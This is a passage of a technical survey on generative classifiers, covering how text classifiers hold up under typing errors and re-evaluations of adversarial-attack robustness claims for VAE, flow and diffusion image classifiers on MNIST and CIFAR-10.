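With r = 0.3 and V = 50,000, the second term is six in a million under every label. The evidence from "trombone" then shrinks from a factor of 3 to about 1.07, while a word with probabilities of 1% and 0.3% keeps nearly all of its weight. This correction needs no retraining, but random words would still disturb the predictions of the words after them. Kasa and colleagues report no such correction, so their results describe generative classifiers that have no information about the noise.

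### Typing and scanning errors

Misspelt words are more common in real text than random words. In *Post-Training Quantization of Generative and Discriminative LSTM Text Classifiers*, Rahaman, Chang and colleagues (2025) imitated typing and scanning errors by replacing up to 10% of the characters at random. At 10%, about 41% of five-letter words contain at least one error. Their LSTMs were much like those of Yogatama and colleagues.

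On clean text, the generative LSTM was slightly less accurate than the discriminative one, with 89.0% against 89.5% on news topics and 95.9% against 97.6% on Wikipedia articles. As characters were corrupted, its accuracy declined more slowly, particularly once more than 2% of them were wrong. This supports the usual claim and conflicts with the transformer results. However, the discriminative baseline may have been weaker than necessary, because it predicted the label from the network's final memory state. Yogatama and colleagues had found in preliminary experiments that averaging all the states worked better.

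The advantage also depended on numerical precision. Rahaman and colleagues stored the networks' numbers with 3 to 8 bits instead of 32 so that the networks would fit on small devices. At 3 or 4 bits, the generative LSTM's accuracy fell sharply once 4% of the characters were wrong, and the discriminative LSTM did better. A generative classifier adds up a score for every word, so small rounding errors may accumulate until they outweigh the difference between two labels. Adding noise to the training data made the compressed generative model more resilient.

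Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that, for models that split words into pieces, changing one character often makes the tokenizer, the program that does the splitting, divide the word quite differently. At a noise level of 10%, one changed character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while one deleted word altered 1.0 to 1.7.

With 10% of the words missing, nine pretrained models that represent the meaning of sentences as vectors kept 87% to 89% of their original score for judging how similar two sentences are. With 10% of the characters wrong, they kept only 51% to 63%. Models with the same tokenizer responded more alike. In a separate experiment, after the same training, a model that reads single characters kept 70% of its score, while three models that read word pieces kept 49% to 55%.

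A comparison of two classifiers under typing errors may reflect differences between their tokenizers more than differences between their training objectives. Kasa and colleagues avoided this problem by changing whole tokens, but their results may therefore not apply to misspelt text.

Tao and colleagues also found that the training objective had a large effect on how models responded to missing words. Eight pretrained encoders lost quality at very different rates, but they declined at almost the same rate after they were all further trained to produce similar vectors for sentences with related meanings. This further training was not generative, so other objectives can also determine how fast a model declines.

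*Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) compares two pretrained diffusion language models with autoregressive models of similar size. Nine kinds of errors, including swapped letters, neighbouring-key typos and missing words, were added to the questions at several rates. The table shows the share of its accuracy on clean questions that each model lost, averaged over the 32 combinations.

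| Task | LLaDA (diffusion) | LLaMA-3 | Dream (diffusion) | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 31.9% | 40.8% | 34.5% | 33.3% |
| Maths problems | 30.6% | 47.0% | 37.4% | 31.5% |
| Multiple-choice science | 25.2% | 35.4% | 20.4% | 20.0% |

LLaDA had a smaller relative loss than LLaMA-3 on every task, but Dream had no advantage over Qwen2.5 and did significantly worse on maths. Yadav and colleagues conclude that resilience depends on the particular model and its training, and that a diffusion objective does not guarantee it. Despite its smaller relative loss, LLaDA averaged only 12.8% accuracy on trivia under noise, against 32.3% for LLaMA-3.

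These diffusion models restore hidden words only in the answer, so errors in the question remain. Yadav and colleagues tried hiding suspicious words in the question so that the model could replace them before answering, but none of the five versions they tested gave a consistent improvement. When a spell-checker chose which words to hide, accuracy on maths problems with neighbouring-key typos fell from 49.5% to 42.5%, because the spell-checker also flagged valid names and mathematical variables.

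The effect of typing errors also depends on the task. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), the performance of Qwen models barely dropped on language inference with 10% typing errors, but it dropped more on mathematical reasoning.

*Beyond Clean Text* (2026) tested event detection in Bangla text with spelling errors or real mistakes by speech recognisers. Pretrained encoders scored higher than generative language models on clean text but lost more under noise. This is not evidence for classifying with Bayes' rule, because a language model that reads a text and then writes a label is estimating p(y|x). The study also measured the loss as an absolute drop in F1, which favours models that start lower. Adding noisy transcripts to the training data significantly narrowed the gap.

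## Attack tests on early deep generative classifiers

In 2018, two groups independently built classifiers of handwritten digits from variational autoencoders and reported that these were harder to attack than ordinary networks. The groups were Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, and Schott, Rauber and colleagues (*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*). Within two years, other researchers had broken Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's best model and found that the approach worked much less well on photographs.

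### The off-manifold argument

Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static. Images of real things make up a very thin region among them, which researchers call the data manifold. Many defences assume that an adversarial perturbation pushes an image off this manifold, where a discriminative network has had no training examples and may output anything. A generative classifier should give such an image a low probability under every label.

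Suppose pictures of cats have a log-likelihood of about −100 under "cat" and −160 under "dog", and pictures of dogs have the reverse. An attacker who wants a cat classified as a dog can lower the "cat" score below −160, but then the image is improbable under both labels and the user can reject it. The attacker can instead raise the "dog" score, but that means making the picture look more like a dog. So the attack should be either detectable from its low likelihoods or large enough to see.

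This works only if the gap of 60 is large compared with the ordinary variation in scores between images. If the scores of real cats under "cat" ranged from −1,000 to 800, a score of −160 would not stand out.

Fetaya and colleagues discuss an early challenge to the argument. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues built a synthetic problem in which an attack could fool a classifier without changing the input's true probability, so the attacked points were still on the manifold. Fetaya and colleagues reply that detection depends on the probability the model assigns, which may still drop where the model errs. But their own theorem shows that even a nearly perfect model cannot guarantee this drop.

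Earlier defences used a generative model only to clean the input. They replaced the input with a similar image that the model could generate, then classified that image with a discriminative network. Schott and colleagues point out that this network is as easy to fool as before. Classifying with the generative model itself removes the vulnerable network.

### Seven ways to connect image and label

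Li and colleagues compared seven models that connect an image x, a label y and hidden variables z in different ways. The arrows in the table show the order in which each model produces x, y and z. G and D stand for generative and discriminative, and B marks a bottleneck, where z is the only connection between image and label. The eighth model is a Bayesian neural network, a discriminative network that randomly switches off some of its units and averages several predictions.

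The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, and the photographs were the airplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. The attacker could change each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most 0.3 for digits and 0.05 for photographs. PGD and MIM are standard attacks that follow the gradient in many small steps. The table shows accuracy under attack.

| Model | Structure | Digits, PGD | Digits, MIM | Photographs, MIM |
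|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | z → y, then both → x | 7.7% | 9.0% | 58.1% |
| GFY | y → z, then both → x | 5.6% | 6.8% | 59.5% |
| GBZ | z → y and z → x | 32.5% | 5.6% | 71.5% |
| GBY | y → z → x | 9.0% | 1.5% | 56.5% |
| DFX | x → z, then both → y | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| DFZ | z → x, then both → y | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| DBX | x → z → y | 6.0% | 19.7% | 6.1% |
| Bayesian network | x → y | 0.5% | 0.1% | 18.7% |

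The generative models did far better on the photographs. The test used only the 1,577 images that every model classified correctly before the attack, so the results don't reflect the generative models' lower accuracy on clean images (89% to 92%, against 95% to 97% for the others). But that difference is much too small to explain their advantage under attack.

The claim that generative classifiers are more robust looks weaker on digits. GBZ kept 32.5% accuracy under PGD but only 5.6% under MIM, and a real attacker would use whichever attack works better. Under the more effective attack for each model, no model kept more than 8%, and the discriminative DBX did about as well as the best generative models. The generative models did better against smaller changes. With a limit of 0.1, they kept 80% to 87% accuracy under PGD, compared with 48% to 58% for the three D models, although the Bayesian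 network also kept 83%.

None of these models had trained on attacked images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes a discriminative network trained on such images, a method called adversarial training. The network was more than 89% accurate on attacked digits, and the same method gave 46% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images across all ten classes. The generative models were more robust than undefended networks, but on digits they were far behind the best defence of the time.

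DFZ is close to what this report calls a pseudo-generative classifier, because it learns to generate images but uses a separate network to predict the label from the image and z. It failed as badly as DFX, which does not model images at all, so learning to model the input was not enough to protect it.

Li and colleagues also tested the off-manifold argument with a detector that rejected an image if its joint probability with the predicted label was unusually low. They set the threshold so that the detector rejected 5% of clean training images. On digits with a limit of 0.3, it caught more than 91% of the successful PGD attacks on each generative model. On photographs with a limit of 0.1, it caught only 8% to 17%, although the changes were visible. Another detector, which requires no model of the image, compared the classifier's output probabilities with their usual values for the predicted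 class. On the same photographs, it caught 37% to 44% of successful attacks on the generative models and 68% to 100% of those on the other four models.

The bottleneck explains part of the pattern on digits. When Li and colleagues increased the number of hidden variables from 16 to 128, DBX became easier to attack. GBY showed a weaker trend, and GBZ showed no clear trend. A narrow bottleneck may help because it forces a model to discard details that an attacker could exploit. But on photographs, the two generative models without a bottleneck did slightly better than GBY, and DBX did badly, so the bottleneck cannot explain the generative models' advantage there.

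### Checks for gradient masking

These classifiers combine several networks with random draws of z, so attacks might have done poorly only because the gradients were unreliable. Li and colleagues checked this with attacks that did not use the classifier's gradients, which should do better if the gradients are the problem. Two computed the perturbation on a substitute network that imitated the classifier, and a third estimated the gradient from the classifier's outputs.

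All three attacks were less effective than PGD and MIM. On digits with a perturbation limit of 0.3, the generative models were 40% to 69% accurate under the substitute-model attacks. On a sample of 1,000 digits, their accuracy was 56% to 79% under the estimated-gradient attack and 2% to 30% under PGD.

Li and colleagues conclude that gradient masking is unlikely to explain the robustness. But comparing PGD with weaker attacks cannot show how close PGD came to the worst case. One of their experiments suggested that it was not very close. When PGD accounted for the random draws of z, GBZ's accuracy on digits with a limit of 0.2 fell from 57.4% to 35.5%.

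They also attacked the classifier and the detector together. The more weight they gave to escaping detection, the less often the attack fooled the classifier, and they concluded that an attacker cannot break both at once. However, their figures imply that the share of digits that fooled GBZ without being detected rose from about 6% to 22% at one intermediate setting.

### Borrowed features for CIFAR-10

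Li and colleagues used only images of airplanes and frogs because their generative models were poor at telling all ten CIFAR-10 classes apart. GFZ and GFY classified fewer than half of the clean images correctly. A much deeper autoregressive model classified 72.4% correctly.

For the full dataset, they took features from a middle layer of VGG16, a discriminative network with 93.6% accuracy, and modelled their distribution in each class. The resulting classifiers had clean accuracy between 88% and 93% and resisted attack better than VGG16 alone. With features from a later layer, the generative classifiers were hardly more robust than DBX, perhaps because VGG16 had by then discarded most of the information a generative model could use to detect an attack.

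Wang (2020), in *Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier*, modelled only the final outputs of a discriminative network. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images stayed at about 95%. On corrupted images, rejecting the 41% with the lowest likelihoods raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 74% to 89% on the rest. The classifier also rejected more attacked images as the perturbations grew, but Wang does not report an attack aimed at the rejection rule.

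### One model per digit

Schott and colleagues trained a separate variational autoencoder for each of the ten digits. To classify an image, their model searches for the latent vector z that best fits the image under each digit's autoencoder. For each digit, it tries 8,000 random values of z and improves the best one in 50 steps. It then chooses the digit whose autoencoder fits the image best. The search replaces the second network that normally estimates z, because an attacker can fool that network too.

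They tested three kinds of limit on the attacker. The first let every pixel change by up to 0.3. The second limited the total distance (the square root of the summed squared changes) to 1.5. The third let 12 pixels change by any amount. The table shows the accuracy after the best of many attacks on each image.

| Classifier | Every pixel, up to 0.3 | Total distance up to 1.5 | Up to 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
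| Ordinary network | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, rounded pixels | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Network with adversarial training | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| Generative | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Generative, rounded pixels | 77% | 39% | 82% |

The generative classifier's 8% in the first column agrees with the results of Li and colleagues. Rounding every pixel to black or white raised it to 77%, but the same step raised an ordinary network from 0% to 64%. Most of that robustness therefore came from MNIST images already being almost black and white.

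The other two columns are better evidence for the generative approach. The adversarially trained network was trained against only the first kind of attack, and changing 12 pixels was enough to fool it every time. Even in the first column, its lead depends on the limit of 0.3 used in its training. The median change needed to fool it was 0.34, compared with 0.44 for the generative classifier with rounded pixels.

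Schott and colleagues also derived a certified radius from the way the classifier scores digits. The score for each digit depends mainly on the distance between the image and the closest picture of that digit that the autoencoder can generate. If the closest "7" is at distance 2 and the closest "1" at distance 5, an attacker who moves the image by 1 can at best change these distances to 3 and 4. The prediction cannot change until the image has moved by 1.5, when the two distances could be equal.

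The average certified radius on MNIST was 0.69, compared with 0.48 for an earlier network with guarantees. The guarantee assumes that the search finds the closest picture, which Schott and colleagues consider nearly true in practice. The smallest successful attacks they found were much larger than the certified radius, with a median distance of 2.3.

Many of these attacks produced images that a person could also read as either digit, as the off-manifold argument predicts. One of Li and colleagues' attacks did the same, often making a 4 resemble a 9. In another test, Schott and colleagues changed random noise until a classifier was at least 90% confident that the image showed a particular digit. The ordinary and adversarially trained networks reached this confidence on unrecognisable images, but the generative classifier did not.

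The search for z prevents an attacker from computing exact gradients, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may have given their model an unfair advantage. They tried to compensate by using estimated gradients, gradient-free attacks and one attack designed for their model. The method did not extend easily to photographs. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, it classified only 54% of clean images correctly.

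### The re-evaluation of 2020

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen published defences they re-examined. Nearly all had already faced some kind of adaptive attack. One of the thirteen was GBZ, which Li and colleagues had found to be their most robust model.

The new attack reduced GBZ's accuracy to below 5% on both datasets, with a limit of 0.3 on digits and about 0.03 on CIFAR-10. On digits, this was only slightly below the 5.6% that MIM had already achieved. The attack had a greater effect on the detector, which caught only 20% of the attacks on digits and 10% of those on CIFAR-10, even before Tramèr and colleagues targeted it. Their final attack on CIFAR-10 used the borrowed VGG16 features and fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

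On digits, the attack on each image succeeded about 90% of the time, because GBZ's predictions were partly random. GBZ estimated its scores from only ten draws of z, so it misclassified the same clean digit in 5% to 10% of repeated runs. An attacker could resubmit an image until the model made a mistake. With the random draws held fixed, the attack succeeded on every digit.

GBZ adds up four terms for each candidate label, but Tramèr and colleagues found that only the term for how well z predicts the label mattered. The others, including the term for how well the model reconstructs the image, hardly differed between labels. So although GBZ was generative in form, the probability of the image had little influence on its decisions. This makes GBZ a weaker test of the off-manifold argument, which requires the image to be much less probable under the wrong label.

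In their re-evaluation, Tramèr and colleagues did not test the other six models or repeat the comparison on airplanes and frogs, so the generative lead there is neither confirmed nor refuted. They also left open whether their attacks would work on Schott and colleagues' classifier.

### Attacks on flow classifiers

Normalizing flows compute p(x|y) exactly and without random draws, which avoids two of the complications in GBZ. Fetaya and colleagues trained flows that classified 99% of MNIST digits and 83% to 84% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their detector rejected images with a low p(x), including 21% of clean CIFAR-10 test images.

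The tests used two attacks, one that follows gradients and one that needs only the predicted label. The second starts from an image of another class and moves towards the original while keeping the wrong prediction. The limit on total distance from the original was 1.5 for digits and 0.13 for CIFAR-10. The table shows how often the attack caused a wrong prediction without being detected, and gives a range where the results differed between two versions of the flow.

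| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients, aimed at the classifier only | 0–1% | 0% |
| Labels only, aimed at the classifier only | 36–43% | 67–72% |
| Gradients, aimed at classifier and detector | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| Labels only, aimed at classifier and detector | 0% | 100% |

The last attack succeeded against the CIFAR-10 flows on every image, though they would have looked safe if tested only with the gradient attack. Fetaya and colleagues note that Li and colleagues did not try this last attack. On the digit flows, an attack that ignored the detector still got past it more than a third of the time.

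Mackowiak and colleagues attacked their ImageNet flows on 200 photographs, trying to make the classifier choose a random target class for each. Every attack succeeded on both the flows and ResNet-50, but the flows required changes about twice as large. The flows that gave the most weight to describing the images required the largest changes. The attacks used one fixed balance between keeping the change small and succeeding, and did not search for the smallest successful change to each image. Part of the difference may therefore arise only because flows are harder to optimise against.

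The two most generative flows were also 100% confident in the wrong class, even when the attack's objective did not require high confidence. The other flows were about as confident in their errors as ResNet-50 was in its errors. A user who relied on the predicted probabilities would therefore have had less warning of these errors from the most generative models.

The likelihood could still help detect attacks. When the attack also targeted the detector, detection remained fairly good for the most generative flow, and such attacks needed even larger changes to the image. Detection fell well below chance for the flows that put more weight on classification. The attacked images had less contrast than the originals. Flows tend to give low-contrast images unusually high likelihoods, which offset the drop in likelihood that the perturbation would otherwise have caused.

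### Why the digit results did not carry over

Fetaya and colleagues looked for the difference between digits and photographs by gradually blending pairs of real images from different classes. A half-and-half blend of a 3 and a 7 is not a digit, and the MNIST flow gave such blends a much lower likelihood than real digits. Every blend passed the detector for only 0.5% of the pairs. On CIFAR-10, every blend of every pair passed, and the blends had a slightly higher likelihood on average than real photographs. An attacker can therefore move from one class to another without producing an image that the detector flags.

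Wrong labels did not make the likelihoods of photographs unusually low either. A test image's likelihoods under its correct label and under the most probable wrong label differed far less than likelihoods normally vary between images. The off-manifold argument assumes that a wrong label lowers the likelihood by more than this normal variation.

To find the cause, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black background of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The flow still classified 98% of the digits correctly. But most of the information needed to describe each image now concerned the background, and the flow again assigned blends of two images as high a probability as real ones. This shows that the problem arises when the label accounts for little of the variation in the image, not when classification is hard, since the task was almost as easy as ordinary MNIST. The experiment tested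 blends rather than attacks, so it is only indirect evidence about robust accuracy.

The same problem probably limits Schott and colleagues' guarantee. An autoencoder can generate a 7 close to a given 7 and far from every 1. If it can generate only blurry animals, a photograph of a cat might be 20 from the closest generated cat and 20.5 from the closest generated dog, which would leave a certified radius of about 0.25.

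The results that still hold are therefore narrower than the original claim. On MNIST, a classifier with one model per digit withstood several kinds of attack that defeated an adversarially trained network, though it might not withstand the strongest possible attacks. On photographs, fooling some generative classifiers required larger changes to the image than fooling undefended networks, but a determined attacker could still make those changes. Schott and colleagues had hoped that better generative models, such as flows, would extend their results to harder images. The flows were more accurate but still failed under attack, as did the score-based classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues.

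## Attack tests on diffusion classifiers

Diffusion classifiers have withstood attacks on photographs better than flows and score-based models have. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports 75.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a classifier that never trained on attacked images, against 70.90% for the best adversarially trained network in the comparison. Without an extra step that alters the image before classification, the classifier's robust accuracy was only 35.94%. Other researchers later defeated the same step when it protected an ordinary network, so the 75.67% figure is doubtful.

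### Results under three kinds of attack

The tests used 512 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. The plain diffusion classifier compares denoising errors between classes at every noise level, instead of at randomly picked levels as is usual. The robust diffusion classifier first adjusts the image to increase its likelihood.

The first attack could change every pixel value by up to 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second could change the pixel values by a total distance of 0.5 across the image. Both came from AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The third, StAdv, slightly shifts the positions of pixels instead of changing their brightness. The table shows accuracy under each attack.

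| Classifier | Clean | Every pixel, up to 8/255 | Total distance up to 0.5 | Shifted pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| Robust diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |
| Network trained against the first attack | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Network trained against the second attack | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |
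| Network trained against perceptually small changes | 75.59% | 47.07% | 64.06% | 39.65% |
| Score-based classifier | 95.04% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HybViT | 95.90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JEM | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% | 0.05% |

Adversarial training worked best against the kind of attack used in training. The network trained against the first attack lost nearly all its accuracy when the attacker shifted pixels instead. The diffusion classifiers were not trained against any particular attack, and their results varied less between attacks, which Chen and colleagues consider a major advantage.

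The results for shifted pixels are suspiciously good, however. The plain diffusion classifier scored exactly the same as on clean images, even though the first attack fooled it on more than half of the images. Either diffusion classifiers are almost immune to small shifts or the attack was poorly suited to them. Raising the attack's limit until it succeeded would help to show which. The robust diffusion classifier leads every adversarially trained network by more than 30 points when averaged over all three attacks, but its lead over the network trained against the first attack is 8.5 points when averaged over the first two.

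The results for HybViT and JEM show that a generative training objective is not enough to make a classifier robust to attack. HybViT is pseudo-generative because it learns to denoise images but predicts the label directly. It failed as completely as DFZ, another pseudo-generative model, had on digits. JEM is a joint energy-based model, like the networks that Chang Ortega and colleagues trained.

### Why similar models gave opposite results

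The score-based classifier and the plain diffusion classifier both learn by removing noise and apply Bayes' rule to the whole image, but they differ in how they estimate log p(x|y).

The score-based classifier adds no noise to the image. It calculates log p(x|y) much as a flow does, by following a deterministic path from the image towards pure noise. The network therefore receives the attacker's pattern intact at the start, and any error at this stage shifts every later point on the path.

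The diffusion classifier adds fresh noise at every level, so an error at one level does not carry over to the next. The final score is an average over all levels. To change the classification, an attacker has to find one pattern that misleads the network at many noise levels. Averaging over noise also limits how abruptly the score can change as the image changes, which makes proofs of robustness possible.

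This explanation fits an experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which using fewer noise levels hardly changed clean accuracy but considerably reduced robust accuracy. They suggest that with fewer levels the denoising error no longer follows the log-likelihood closely. That cannot be the whole reason, because the score-based classifier computes the log-likelihood directly and still had 0% robust accuracy. It seems more likely that fewer levels give the attacker fewer conditions to satisfy.

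Averaging over noise alone does not protect a classifier either. Chen and colleagues also trained a version of the diffusion network with a standard classification loss, which required it to label images correctly but not to denoise them well. It reached 82.48% accuracy on clean test images and 0% under attack, and the pictures it generated resembled noise. Chen and colleagues suggest that denoising forces a network to learn robust features, but say they do not fully understand the result.

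These failures suggest that a diffusion classifier needs both denoising training and averaging over noise at test time. Neither comparison was fully controlled, because the score-based model differed from the diffusion classifier in more than its calculation, and the network trained to classify had overfitted, with 91.79% accuracy on its training images.

The plain diffusion classifier did much better under the second attack than under the first, probably because the second attack allowed a smaller total change to the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255, the first attack's limit, moves the image a distance of √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. That is more than three times the 0.5 allowed in the second attack.

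### The theorem about an optimal diffusion model

Chen and colleagues also work out how a perfect diffusion classifier would behave. They take a fixed collection of labelled images and ask which noise predictions have the smallest possible error on it. The best model keeps every image in the collection. When it receives a noisy image x(t) and a class y, it works out how likely each stored image of that class is to have produced x(t). The weight of a stored image xᵢ is proportional to

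exp( −‖x(t) − √a(t) · xᵢ‖² / (2(1 − a(t))) )

so stored images that resemble the noisy one count most. Let m(y) be the weighted average of the stored images of class y. The classifier's score for that class then becomes

score(y) = −E[ a(t)/(1 − a(t)) · ‖x − m(y)‖² ]

where E is the average over noise levels and noise draws, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. The factor a(t)/(1 − a(t)) is large when there is little noise. At those levels nearly all the weight falls on the closest stored image of each class, so the classifier works much like a search for the nearest neighbour.

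AutoAttack did not fool this classifier on any test image, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel or a total distance of up to 0.5. Chen and colleagues take this 100% robust accuracy as support for their view that modelling images accurately makes classification robust. The trained model had a much larger denoising error on attacked images than the optimal model. Chen and colleagues attribute the trained classifier's robust accuracy of 35.94% to poor density estimates or to a large gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood.

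But the collection included the test images. An attacked test image is at most 1.74 away from its original, which the optimal model has stored with the correct label. If the nearest image of any other class is 8 away from the original, it is still at least 6.26 away from the attacked image. A nearest-neighbour search with access to the test set would pass the same test without any model of what cats or trucks look like.

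The theorem therefore describes a model that has perfectly memorised its training images. Such a model would be optimal for those images, but it would classify new photographs by their distance from old ones, which is a poor way to recognise objects. The theorem also does not show that robust accuracy rises steadily as a model approaches the optimum. Fetaya and colleagues' example of the ball and the shell shows that an almost perfect generative classifier can still fail on half of its inputs.

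### The likelihood step

The robust diffusion classifier alters each image before classifying it:

1. Add noise to the image at one randomly chosen level.
2. Let the diffusion model predict the noise without a class label, and find the change to the image that would reduce its error fastest.
3. Move the image in that direction, combined with the directions of earlier steps, but keep every pixel within 8/255 of the image received.
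4. Repeat until five steps are complete, then classify the result.

A smaller error means a higher ELBO on log p(x), so the steps move the image towards regions to which the model assigns higher probability. If the limit on the change is too small, the image stays close to where the attacker put it, and if the limit is too large, the image may turn into one of another class.

The likelihood step does not need a generative classifier. When Chen and colleagues put it in front of an ordinary discriminative WideResNet, the network kept 71.68% accuracy under the first attack. Replacing the WideResNet with a diffusion classifier raised accuracy by only 4 points, to 75.67%. Under the same attack, the WideResNet with the likelihood step was twice as accurate as a diffusion classifier without it. In the terms used for corruptions, most of the apparent gain came from cleaning the input first.

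The 4-point gain somewhat understates the diffusion classifier's contribution, because the 75.67% comes from a faster version. A slower version, which handled one class at a time like the plain diffusion classifier, reached 80.07%. In another test, Chen and colleagues first cleaned the images with DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it step by step. Accuracy was 53.52% when a discriminative network classified the cleaned images and 69.92% when a diffusion classifier did.

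The likelihood step also depended heavily on randomness. Chen and colleagues tried using every noise level at each step instead of one random level, which estimates the same average error more precisely. Robust accuracy with the WideResNet classifying the output fell from 71.68% to 2.34%. They argue that random steps smooth out the small irregularities that attackers exploit, but the randomness may only have masked the gradients.

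### How strong were the attacks?

To attack the robust diffusion classifier, an attacker needs to know how changing the original image affects the result after all five steps. Each step already contains a gradient, so the attacker has to compute a gradient of a gradient, which takes a lot of memory. The main test avoided this by using backward pass differentiable approximation, a shortcut that computes gradients as if the five steps had left the image unchanged.

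Chen and colleagues checked the approximation against exact gradients using only one likelihood step, because they lacked the memory for more. The classifier kept 69.53% accuracy under exact gradients and 69.92% under approximate ones, so they conclude that approximate gradients are good enough. However, the approximation ignores the effect of the steps, so it should be most accurate when there is only one, and the check provides little evidence about its accuracy with five.

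The other checks are useful but do not fill this gap. Repeated gradients for the diffusion classifier pointed in nearly the same direction, so randomness probably did not weaken the attack much. An attack designed to also keep the image probable, so that the likelihood step would not change it, did slightly worse than the main one. In a test on 64 images, averaging the gradients over five or ten random draws did not make the attack stronger either. All these attacks on the five-step version still used approximate gradients.

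DiffPure's history is a reason for caution. Nie and colleagues proposed it in 2022 and reported 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. Chen and colleagues themselves reduced this to 44.53% by computing the gradients exactly. *ADBM* (2024), which shares an author with their paper, reports a similar 45.83%.

In *DiffHammer* (2024), Wang, Fu and colleagues tested the likelihood step itself, again with a WideResNet behind it and 512 CIFAR-10 images. They argue that averaging gradients works badly against a random defence. Different random draws may have different weaknesses, so their gradients can pull the attack in conflicting directions. Their attack looks for draws that share a weakness and concentrates on those. The table shows accuracy with changes of up to 8/255. In the last column, the attacker can submit each image ten times and needs to succeed only once.

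| Attack on the likelihood step | Average accuracy | Accuracy over ten submissions |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.77% | 74.61% |
| Approximate gradients | 55.27% | 27.54% |
| AutoAttack | 32.56% | 17.97% |
| PGD with full gradients | 17.99% | 9.38% |
| Attack on shared weaknesses | 16.15% | 8.01% |

Full gradients alone reduced accuracy to about 18%, so the defence failed even without the new attack. The approximation Chen and colleagues relied on missed most of the successful attacks. Even with no attacker, a quarter of the images were misclassified at least once in ten attempts because of the random steps.

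Full gradients do not always make an attack stronger. Wang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 4/255 to images from Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. PGD with full gradients reduced the likelihood step's accuracy to 55.31%, while approximate gradients reduced it to 28.28%. Testing with a single attack, even a carefully chosen one, can therefore greatly overstate the robustness of a random defence.

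The true robustness may be lower still. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found errors in how earlier studies, including *DiffHammer*, had computed gradients through diffusion-based cleaning. Correcting these errors lowered DiffPure's accuracy over ten submissions from 22.66% to 10.16% under the attack on shared weaknesses. A majority vote over ten cleaned copies raised it to 38.28%, but an attack that spread smooth changes over neighbouring pixels reduced it to about 3%, even with voting over 128 copies. Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure and similar defences but not the likelihood step.

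Neither *DiffHammer* nor *DiffBreak* tests a diffusion classifier, so they do not directly refute the robust diffusion classifier's 75.67% accuracy. A diffusion classifier could be harder to fool than a WideResNet when each follows the likelihood step. But an approximate-gradient attack that misses the step's weakness in one system is poor evidence that the step is strong in another. If the step offers little protection against a better attack, the robust diffusion classifier's accuracy may be closer to the plain one's 35.94%.

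That lower figure is more trustworthy because AutoAttack can follow the plain classifier's gradients directly. It is still an upper limit, since a better attack might succeed more often. Even so, keeping about a third of decisions correct without training on attacks is a real improvement on the 0% of the score-based classifier and of the diffusion network trained only to classify.

### Small samples and other datasets

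With 512 images, the margin of error on a robust accuracy of 75.67% is nearly four points in either direction. The robust diffusion classifier's lead over the best adversarially trained network is about 24 images. The sample does not seem unusually easy or hard, because the adversarially trained network's accuracy on it was close to the published figure for the full test set. The strength of the attack is therefore a more serious problem than the choice of images.

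Chen and colleagues used even fewer images for their other datasets. On 128 images from CIFAR-100, with changes of up to 8/255, the plain diffusion classifier kept 39.06% accuracy, the robust one 53.12%, and an adversarially trained network 42.67%. On 256 images from nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, with a limit of 4/255, the robust diffusion classifier scored 58.40% and the best adversarially trained network 56.64%, a difference of four or five images. The larger gap on CIFAR-100 is less likely to be due to chance, but it depends on the same approximate attack.

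*Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a diffusion classifier that uses only four timesteps, which makes it practical to evaluate on the whole test set.

### The cost of a prediction

Small samples are common in this field because diffusion classifiers are slow and an attack has to run them many times. Chen and colleagues measured the computation needed to classify one CIFAR-10 image on a single graphics card, and the next table gives their results. T is the number of noise levels, and the factor of 10 is the number of classes.

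| Classifier | Network evaluations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 1 | 0.01 s |
| Likelihood step and WideResNet | 6 | 0.10 s |
| DiffPure and WideResNet | 101 | 0.60 s |
| Robust diffusion classifier, all classes together | T + 5 | 1.43 s |
| Plain diffusion classifier | 10 × T | 9.76 s |
| Robust diffusion classifier, one class at a time | 10 × T + 5 | 9.86 s |
| Score-based classifier | 300 × T | 15.78 s |

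The plain diffusion classifier took nearly a thousand times as long as an adversarially trained network.

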